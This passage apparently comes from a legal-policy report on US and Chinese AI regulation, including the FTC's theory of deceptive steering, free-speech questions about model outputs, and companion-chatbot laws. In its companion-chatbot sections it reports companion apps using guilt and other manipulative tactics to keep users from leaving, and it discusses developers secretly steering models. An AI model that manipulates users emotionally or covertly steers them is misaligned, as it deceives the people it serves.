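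The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two laws (2026) lists an exemption for chatbots that provide information under an acceptable use policy. The new law would therefore not normally cover the example assistant's answers about abortion, but it would cover the assistant's rankings of job applicants.

The suit has made little progress since April. xAI must request its injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The state held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. As of 16 November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. When xAI files, it will have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the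 duty it challenged no longer exists.

The stay also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, so McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law* treats enforcement of SB 26-189 as suspended. If the stay is still in force on 1 January, companies will have duties that the attorney general cannot enforce, and they will remain protected under the order's wording from enforcement over violations in that period even after the stay ends. The stay binds only the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue an employer under ordinary discrimination law.

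### The FTC's theory of deceptive steering

The federal government has also used consumer law against Colorado's approach. A bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, as an attempt to achieve the moratorium's goal without Congress. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the FTC to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive business practices, overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". It named Colorado's 2024 Act as a law that might force models to produce false results.

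The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners approved by two votes to none and released on 1 July, almost four months late. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow.
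2. Customers reasonably believe this and rely on the answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other objective defeats that expectation.
4. The difference matters to customers, so hiding it is probably deceptive under Section 5.

For the first two steps, the FTC relies on AI companies' advertising and on evidence that users trust models' answers. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It also cites a magazine column, based on Anthropic research, for the claim that more than 90% of users do not check a model's answers.

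The theory covers deliberate choices, not honest errors. A hallucination, a false statement caused by a model's technical limits, does not by itself violate Section 5, but a company may not mislead customers about how often hallucinations occur. The FTC's main example of steering is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) also lists pursuing "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. It does not matter whether the company's motive is profit, public pressure or compliance with state law.

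The example about sensitive topics could apply to a company that is trying to be neutral. Users can see what the assistant in the example is doing if it says that it takes no side on abortion, but not if it silently leaves abortion out of a summary of a candidate's policies, which the FTC could call steering.

A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its model prioritises. It cannot bury the notice in its terms of service, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from what users expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says it is unclear whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with discrimination law.

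The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law. But it argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would conflict with Section 5 and would therefore be pre-empted, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal on 31 August 2026, so anyone relying on its wording should check for a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets Section 5. It would create no new duties, and courts would decide for themselves whether the interpretation was right.

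### Where the deception theory is strong and where it is weak

The FTC received comments from organisations with very different politics, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and R Street, a free-market think tank (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026).

In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Bilal Sayyed (2026) supports part of the proposal, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that hallucinations differ from deliberate steering. The FTC would need no new legal theory to challenge a provably false express claim, such as if the example assistant's maker advertised it as "free of political bias" while its system prompt contained an instruction to favour one party.

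But Sayyed rejects the implied promise, which is the weakest part of the theory. Moriarty compares it with *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this argument because it could make almost any omission deceptive. They instead treated the silence as an unfair practice, which required evidence of harm to consumers. The new statement does not allege unfairness.

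Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that the FTC cites no survey of what people expect from AI. They also note that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, and that customers choose products partly because of such differences. The 90% figure can't substitute for such a survey, because it may show that people trust the answers but not what anyone promised them.

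Still, the implied promise is plausible for plain facts. A shop that sells a calculator need not advertise that it adds correctly, and a user who asks the example assistant for the legal time limit on abortion expects the real one. The theory works much less well for "Is abortion wrong?", because that question has no neutral answer for a developer to depart from. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

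Moriarty notes that the statement's legal analysis concerns what companies claim about their models, although much of its rhetoric is about what models tell users. On that analysis, a company may make its chatbot as left-wing or right-wing as it likes, provided it doesn't lead customers to expect something else. The theory could also support cases unrelated to ideology, such as one against a chatbot that secretly recommends its advertisers' products.

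Civil-rights groups worry more about the effect on discrimination law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. The ACLU (2026) raised First Amendment concerns and called the proposal a "thinly veiled" attempt to override state law. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The Center is right that the two goals need not conflict, since a hiring tool that underrates good applicants because of their headscarves is both biased and inaccurate. But they can conflict when a developer alters a correct figure because it dislikes what the figure suggests.

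### Whether the charge against Colorado survives the repeal

In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported that the Colorado law at the centre of the federal attack had already been repealed. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote to its statement that Colorado "materially revised" the law, but adds that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC objects that AI companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause, and so might alter their models to protect themselves.

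Little of the original charge applies to SB 26-189. The 2024 Act created a duty that a developer might have tried to meet by altering outputs, though it did not expressly require anyone to build ideology into a model. SB 26-189 has no such duty. It limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract, and to the developer's own share of the fault. The maker of the example assistant could leave its answers unchanged and still reduce its risk considerably by excluding hiring from the permitted uses and enforcing that rule.

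The remaining argument is that any liability for discrimination gives a developer some reason to change its model. Federal employment and housing law create the same incentive. The incentive also falls short of the conflict the FTC describes, because a state law can make deception tempting without requiring it. A developer that changes its model for Colorado can comply with both laws by disclosing the change, which Sayyed thinks undercuts the case for pre-emption.

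The FTC could answer that federal law also overrides state laws that obstruct its purpose, even where a company can obey both. Moriarty doubts this would work, because a company could follow even Colorado's original law without undermining the FTC Act. He adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of pre-emption "an incoherent doctrine" as Virginia's solicitor general. There is also a precedent against enforcing policy statements as law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast that rested on the communications regulator's statement of internet principles.

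### Whether a model's answer is speech

Even if a court accepted the FTC's reading of Section 5, a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model answers.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about posts as protected expression. The ruling concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but it also wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private speech to achieve the balance it prefers. A developer that trains its model to describe several views on abortion makes a choice similar to a platform's choices about posts. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) draws on *Moody* and on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011),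 which protected video games even though what appears on the screen depends on the player.

A developer differs from a platform, however, because it shapes a model's tendencies instead of arranging posts that people have written, and nobody reads the model's answers before the user does. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that lets an AI decide which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice at all.

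A trial judge shared some of this doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the output with protected media such as video games, but in the judge's view it had not explained why words assembled by a language model were speech. She still allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

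The 2026 rulings have not settled the question. The Colorado stay rests on an agreement between the parties. In September a federal court refused to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI had challenged the law as a restriction on speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court's main reasons were xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

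If an answer is speech, it could be the developer's, the deployer's or the user's. The developer has the best claim to an answer that follows a rule it wrote, such as OpenAI's instruction that a model should condemn slavery. A deployer, such as a clinic chain, has a better claim than the developer to answers shaped by its system prompt. When a user asks for an essay against abortion and edits it, the result is mostly the user's. No one has an obvious claim to a hallucination, because no one intended it.

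This is a problem for the FTC because its proposal exempts hallucinations and targets deliberate steering, the part of a model's behaviour that most resembles a developer's own expression. The proposal is easier to defend if it punishes only false advertising, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson himself dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, arguing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment.

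Users also have rights, which may not depend on who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing for foreign mail it considered communist propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, without asking whether the foreign senders had any. A court could similarly protect someone who wants to read the example assistant's views on abortion, even if it decided that the answer had no human speaker. This seems a safer basis than treating every output as the company's opinion.

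### What a company may have to disclose

The FTC's disclosure option raises a separate free-speech question, because the First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a statement of a company's "ideological objectives" is neither. The FTC would have a developer announce that training its model to avoid stereotypes makes it less accurate, even though the developer may believe that the training improves accuracy.

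The three groups suggest requiring companies to publish facts they already have, such as training sources or the system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts. Publishing these facts would inform users without making a company admit to a bias it denies, though a system prompt does not show what a model learned in training.

Courts have not settled when the law can require companies to disclose how they handle contested content. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In August 2026 a judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, challenging a similar law there (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*). A law requiring an AI company to label its model's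 politics would probably face the same arguments.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

The government has more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. An agency that commissions a leaflet may decide what it says, and an agency that buys an assistant can likewise require it not to express opinions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the 2025 order against "woke AI" may be lawful for the models federal agencies buy. They object to applying its list of disfavoured ideas to the private market, where a company cannot avoid Section 5 by declining a government contract.

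The government's freedom as a buyer also has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. By analogy, an agency applying M-26-04 can specify how its own version of the example assistant should behave, but it probably can't require the company to change its public chatbot. The government also generally may not end a contract to punish a company for its opinions.

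Informal pressure is harder to challenge. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten enforcement to coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The three groups fear that officials will use the FTC's vague standard to make such threats, and they note that the agency's examples of steering all involve left-wing aims. They argue that the administration took no action when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and that the Pentagon gave xAI a $200 million contract soon after another Grok scandal.

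The FTC's choice of examples is better evidence of favouritism than the contract, which is poor evidence because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar awards at the same time. To convince courts that it is enforcing a rule about advertising, the FTC could add an example of hidden right-wing steering and cite it in a case.

The groups also call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction that operates before anyone speaks. This seems to be their weakest free-speech argument, because nobody needs the FTC's approval to release a model, although the cost of an investigation might still persuade a cautious company to change its model.

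### Reducing stereotypes in answers about crime

Suppose the example assistant's maker asks it for 1,000 short stories about a burglar in a particular city, and the burglar is an immigrant in 620 of them. Immigrants make up 10% of the city's population and 15% of the people convicted of burglary there. After retraining, the burglar is an immigrant in 160 stories. These figures are invented. The retraining brought the stories closer to the conviction records, so it is hard to call it a suppression of accuracy.

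But as a side effect of the retraining, the assistant now tells users who ask that immigrants and everyone else have the same conviction rate, when on these figures the rate for immigrants is about 1.6 times as high. If the developer did not know about this, the FTC should treat it as an ordinary error. If the developer finds out and keeps the answer because it prefers the message, it has done almost exactly what the FTC describes in its example about historical injustices.

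Suppose a landlord uses the assistant to screen tenants, and it marks down applicants with foreign names as likely criminals. The table compares what each legal theory would require in ordinary chat and in tenant screening.

| Legal theory | Answers in general chat | Tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 as the FTC has usually applied it | Advertising that matches the assistant's behaviour | The same for claims made to landlords |
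| The FTC's proposed theory | No notice for the corrected stories; a prominent notice or a correction for the false rates | A prominent notice if the tool puts another aim ahead of accuracy |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Nothing for ordinary answers | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and an impact assessment by the landlord |
| SB 26-189 | Nothing, if the exemption for chatbots applies | Documentation for the landlord; notice to applicants and an explanation after a refusal |
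| Housing discrimination law | Usually nothing | A design that does not penalise national origin, directly or through names |
| First Amendment | Limits on the government's power to dictate answers or compel opinions | Little protection for a discriminatory decision |

The screening tool is the easier case. The developer can remove names from the applications and test whether the gap disappears. Removing names doesn't give anyone extra points for being foreign, so the Justice Department's objection to adjusting results by group would not apply. It also doesn't make the tool less accurate unless names predict who will be a bad tenant, and even then housing law would not let the landlord use them as a stand-in for national origin.

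For general chat, the developer could keep the retrained model and add a notice such as "This assistant does not compare crime rates by nationality." The notice would be factual if the developer also made the assistant decline such questions instead of answering them falsely, and it would probably satisfy the FTC if users saw it when they asked. The notice "We put equity ahead of accuracy" might also satisfy the FTC, but a law requiring the developer to publish it would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a law requiring the factual notice.

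Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. Here the developer should keep the test results from before and after retraining, including the tests that revealed the side effect. It would be better still to retrain the assistant again to give the correct rates and explain that convictions reflect policing as well as who commits burglary. The assistant could do this without bringing the stereotype back into its stories, and the developer would then have no hidden objective to disclose.

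## Designing personas and companions

The example assistant's maker gave it the voice of a blunt old friend. That choice has legal consequences regardless of what the assistant says about abortion or burglary. China and a growing number of US states now regulate chatbots that act as companions. Their laws, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, cover what a persona claims to be, how it shows affection, what it remembers and how it responds when a user is in danger. The EU has no law specific to companions, but its AI Act requires providers to let users know they are talking to AI and bans some ways of exploiting vulnerable people.

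### Which products the laws cover

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures apply to services that offer the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. Customer service, question answering, work tools and teaching tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins doubts that the Measures cover companies serving China from abroad because, unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, the Measures do not mention foreign providers. The 2023 rules still apply alongside the Measures.

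In the US, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Washington's HB 2225 has a similar test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that a tutor or a general chatbot can meet a capability test even if nobody designed it as a companion. Oregon's SB 1546 instead bases its test on how the chatbot behaves.

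New York has two relevant laws. The first, Article 47 of its General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. Because a system must do all three to be covered, the example assistant could fall outside Article 47 by never asking users how they feel.

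The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which creates Article 48, protects minors from any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. The governor signed the bill in October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

| Law | In force | Reminders that the user is talking to AI, or to watch the time | Crisis duty | Main penalty |
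|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | 15 July 2026 | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Suspension; fines up to RMB 200,000 |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Every 3 hours for known minors | Refer the user to crisis services | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| New York Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start and every 3 hours | Refer the user to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day |
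| New York Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None | No output that promotes or facilitates self-harm | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Refer the user, including for eating disorders | Actual damages, which a court may increase |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Every 3 hours for minors | Refer the user, then intervene further if distress continues | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |

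MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes similar laws in seven other states. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for everyone. Idaho and Nebraska require them only for minors, and Connecticut has the same intervals as Washington.

The maximum fine in China is about $30,000, so suspension is a greater threat to a popular service. New York's attorney general enforces both of the state's laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* is the source for the daily penalty under Article 47. California, Oregon and Washington let users sue. Washington courts can award up to three times the actual damages, but the increase can't exceed $25,000 (Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*).

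### Claimed identity

California's SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is AI for every user the operator knows is a minor, but for other users only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. New York's Article 47 requires a notice for all users, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. China requires effective measures to make clear that the user is dealing with AI. A notice does little good if the persona then claims to be as real as the user, so Washington also requires safeguards against claims to be human. Companies there must therefore change the model's behaviour as well as the interface.

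Article 48 goes further by barring a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or feels human emotions. Taken literally, this would stop the example assistant from playing Abraham Lincoln to help a 15-year-old with her history homework. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and may need to clarify this.

The same law bans deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature". Whether an AI system could have experiences is disputed, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the question open, but New York has adopted the answer "no" for users under 18. This is understandable, because a lonely teenager may find it hard to leave a persona that claims to suffer when she goes. However, a model that honestly expressed uncertainty about its own nature might break the law.

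Article 48 also bars a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with a minor. Other laws protect adults from false credentials. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that their care comes from a licensed health professional. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI alone. In China, a companion that offers medical or financial services must also follow the rules for those professions. The example assistant can explain what a panic attack is, but its maker should not give the persona the title "Dr".

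China has published separate draft rules on digital humans. They would require a prominent label and ban using someone's personal information to create a digital human without their consent, GDN Online reports. In the US, a person whom a chatbot imitates would mostly have to rely on state laws against the commercial use of a name or likeness.

### Emotional style

China regulates a persona's emotional style for adults as well as children. Article 8 of the Measures concerns catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Translations differ on how these are connected. Latham & Watkins uses "and", which suggests that excessive catering is illegal only if it also does damage, whereas Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". Article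 10 separately forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

The clause on excessive catering did not appear in the December 2025 draft, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates. That draft required training data to be consistent with the core socialist values and to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The final version keeps only the first requirement. Geopolitechs thought companies would struggle to put the second into practice. The content bans also cover "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that reject its own. This is awkward for a persona designed to be sympathetic, because a user who complains about the Party's past may expect a friend to agree.

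US states have mostly limited such rules to minors. Washington restricts AI companions from praising users excessively, discouraging breaks, promoting isolation from family, and building romantic bonds. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it also restricts appeals for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon bans output that would "simulate emotional dependence". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the laws define neither "excessive praise" nor "emotional dependence". Telling a nervous 14-year-old that her first poem is wonderful might be encouragement or a violation, depending on how often the assistant does it and who is judging.

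New York's Article 48 bans flattery, emotional appeals and unprompted questions about a minor's feelings. It also bans output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even when the user asks for them. If a 16-year-old asks "Is abortion wrong?", the example assistant may set out the main views but may not reply "I think it is." The ban applies equally to both sides, but it covers only framing. The reply "Abortion is wrong" could arguably pass because it doesn't present the position as the assistant's own, although it might influence the teenager more.

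That part of Article 48 looks vulnerable under the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case, the Supreme Court held that minors have speech rights and that a state cannot freely decide which ideas they may encounter. New York has a stronger case for banning invented feelings, which could deceive a child, than for banning an opinion the child asked for.

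### Relationship role

China's final Measures ban virtual partners, relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent and forbidden services to simulate the relatives of elderly users. The final Measures drop the ban on simulating elderly users' relatives, encourage companionship services for elderly people, and require providers to give them safety warnings and help with healthy use.

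As a result, a company may offer an 80-year-old widow a persona that behaves like her son, but may not offer a bereaved 15-year-old one that behaves like his grandmother. A reason for the difference is that a child is still learning what to expect from a family, while the widow knows that the persona is not her son. But age is only a rough guide to vulnerability, since a confused 80-year-old may not know this, and an old person with savings is an attractive target for fraud. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone and suggest considering mental condition as well.

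An adult in China may have a virtual girlfriend, but not a sexually explicit one, because the Measures ban pornographic content for all users. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but it does not restrict romance. Washington also restricts romantic role-play with minors, and New York's Article 48 rules out any personal relationship between chatbots and minors, including friendship.

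Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the Chinese draft with the 2025 New York and California laws and argues that the US treats AI as a neutral tool, leaving users to decide how close a relationship should be and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. China, in Xin's account, recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. The contrast was fair at the time, but it no longer fits how US states treat minors, because a legislature that bans a chatbot from being a 17-year-old's friend is also deciding what kind of relationship is good for her.

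### Memory and session length

Article 48 forbids a chatbot to use a minor's personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. If a minor talks about a break-up on Tuesday evening, the chatbot can't use those details in a new session on Wednesday. This makes it much harder for the chatbot to build a relationship with the minor, but also harder for it to notice that the minor has sounded more hopeless every day for a week. The law has no explicit exception for using earlier messages to detect a crisis.

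China addresses memory mainly through data rights. Users may copy or delete their chat histories, and a company needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information in them. The draft rules required that consent for all interaction data. They would also have let parents demand that a company delete a child's conversations. Geopolitechs objected that a 16-year-old might lose years of conversations with her only confidant because a parent thought she was addicted. The final text does not give parents that power.

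Chinese services must remind users to watch the time after two hours of continuous use. The draft would have required them to suggest a pause. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also remind the user prominently that the content comes from AI. The California and Oregon reminders tell minors to take a break. California's requirement applies to "continuing" interactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the time count would restart after a few minutes away from the screen.

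China also requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) documents the practice this rule targets. It examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found guilt, appeals to curiosity or other manipulative tactics in more than a third. In tests on 3,300 US adults, some of these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed largely out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. An "old friend" persona that says "Leaving already?" is using a similar but milder tactic.

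### Treatment of minors

SB 243's protections for minors apply only when an operator actually knows a user's age, which gives operators some reason not to find out. Oregon's protections also apply when an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor, and Washington's cover products directed at children.

California changed its approach on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law imposes time limits for minors, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Operators must also assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits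 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

New York's Article 48 has a similar effect. A company may offer the prohibited features only to users it has verified are adults, so an adult who refuses the check gets the teenager's version. A user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The company must offer more than one way of checking, including one that needs no government identification or preserves the user's anonymity. It must delete the information immediately after the check, with limited exceptions.

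In China, users must register and provide their age and a guardian's or emergency contact's details. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any companion service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Users wrongly identified as minors can appeal.

### Response to crisis

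All the state companion laws in MultiState's survey require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, usually including a referral to a crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to threats against other people. Oregon requires "additional intervention" if the user's distress continues, but does not define the term. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether operators would have to do more than provide resources, and notes that a failed Virginia bill would have required reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police.

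China requires more direct intervention. When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the provider finds clear signs of self-harm, another threat to life or a major financial loss, it must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft rules would also have required a human operator to take over if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The final version omits this, perhaps because a large service would need trained staff at all hours.

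Under SB 1119, Californian operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor. In many families, that could save a life. But a gay teenager whose despair comes from his parents' hostility may be less safe once they know, and a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in anyone. China's rule raises the same problem for adults, since a woman in a violent marriage may well have her husband as her emergency contact. A company could reduce the danger by letting users name more than one contact and telling them in advance what would trigger an alert.

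### The Replika case and US enforcement

The best-known penalty against a companion provider predates all these laws and was imposed under data protection law. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had given users inadequate privacy information and had not checked ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found the age checks Luka later introduced deficient. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

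The decision has influenced people who want to regulate whether an adult may love a chatbot and how affectionate a chatbot may be, though it settled neither question. Geopolitechs quotes Li Qiangzhi, an official at a Chinese government research academy, who cited Replika's penalty when explaining why China needed the new rules.

In the US, the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how seven companies assess and reduce harm to children from companion chatbots, without accusing them of wrongdoing. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the company in the *Garcia* case, in January 2026 under consumer-protection and other state law. The state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm while presenting its product as safe. The suit shows that a state can challenge a companion's design without a law specific to companion chatbots,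 though it may have to prove deception or unfairness. A user suing under SB 243 can rely on a specific breach, such as a missing notice, but must also show that the breach caused an injury.

### Evidence on dependence and well-being

Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 1119 (Padilla)* says that many studies point to the "addictive nature" of companion chatbots, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

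The largest long trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about sessions of two or three hours.

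Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that over a week, users continued to feel less lonely after conversations. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The students were volunteers describing their own experience, and people harmed by the app may have stopped using it before the survey.

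The evidence supports some duties better than others. The experiments on farewells are a good reason to protect users' ability to leave a conversation. Crisis referrals need less proof because they are easy to provide and the harm they are meant to prevent is grave. No study described here compares reminders every two hours with reminders every three, or shows that romance with a chatbot is worse for people than friendship with one. Even the most common duty, reminding users that they are talking to AI, has critics. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and that frequent reminders could make an isolated person feel worse.

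### Who decides how much attachment is too much

Suppose a widow talks to the example assistant for three hours every evening and sees her sister less often than she used to. A Chinese provider may have to decide whether this is excessive dependence. The Measures don't specify a number of hours, and even longer use would not settle the matter if the sister were unkind or lived far away. The provider has to judge how much human company a person ought to want, which is contested.

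Supporters of regulation can answer that the company has already made that decision by designing a persona that keeps her talking, and that it earns money from the result. Dependence can also weaken the capacity for choice that an argument from autonomy relies on. This is a strong argument against manipulative design, but a weaker one against attachment itself. Adults may choose a solitary hobby or an unsuitable partner without the state judging whether they are too attached. Taking a relationship away can also hurt people. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, many users described grief at the change in their companions.

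A less obvious problem is privacy, because a provider must analyse its users' most intimate conversations to detect dependence or despair. Dong and Wang's proposal to consider mental condition would protect a fragile 30-year-old whom the Measures now treat like any other adult, but it would require companies to infer who is mentally ill. A duty is easier to defend for adults the less it depends on such inferences. Anyone can check whether a persona admits to being AI and lets its users leave, and the check doesn't require reading users' private conversations or deciding what counts as friendship.

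### The blunt old friend under the strictest rules

The table applies the strictest rule for each design choice to a 15-year-old user, as if every law applied to her at once.

| Design choice | Original persona | Redesigned persona | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | Tells stories about its youth | Says it is AI at the start and every hour | New York Article 48; Washington |
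| Opinions | Says what it thinks about abortion | Describes the main views | New York Article 48 |
| Emotional style | Asks "How are you holding up?" unprompted | Discusses feelings only when she raises them, without flattery | New York Article 48 |
| Relationship role | Old friend | Assistant with no personal relationship | New York Article 48 |
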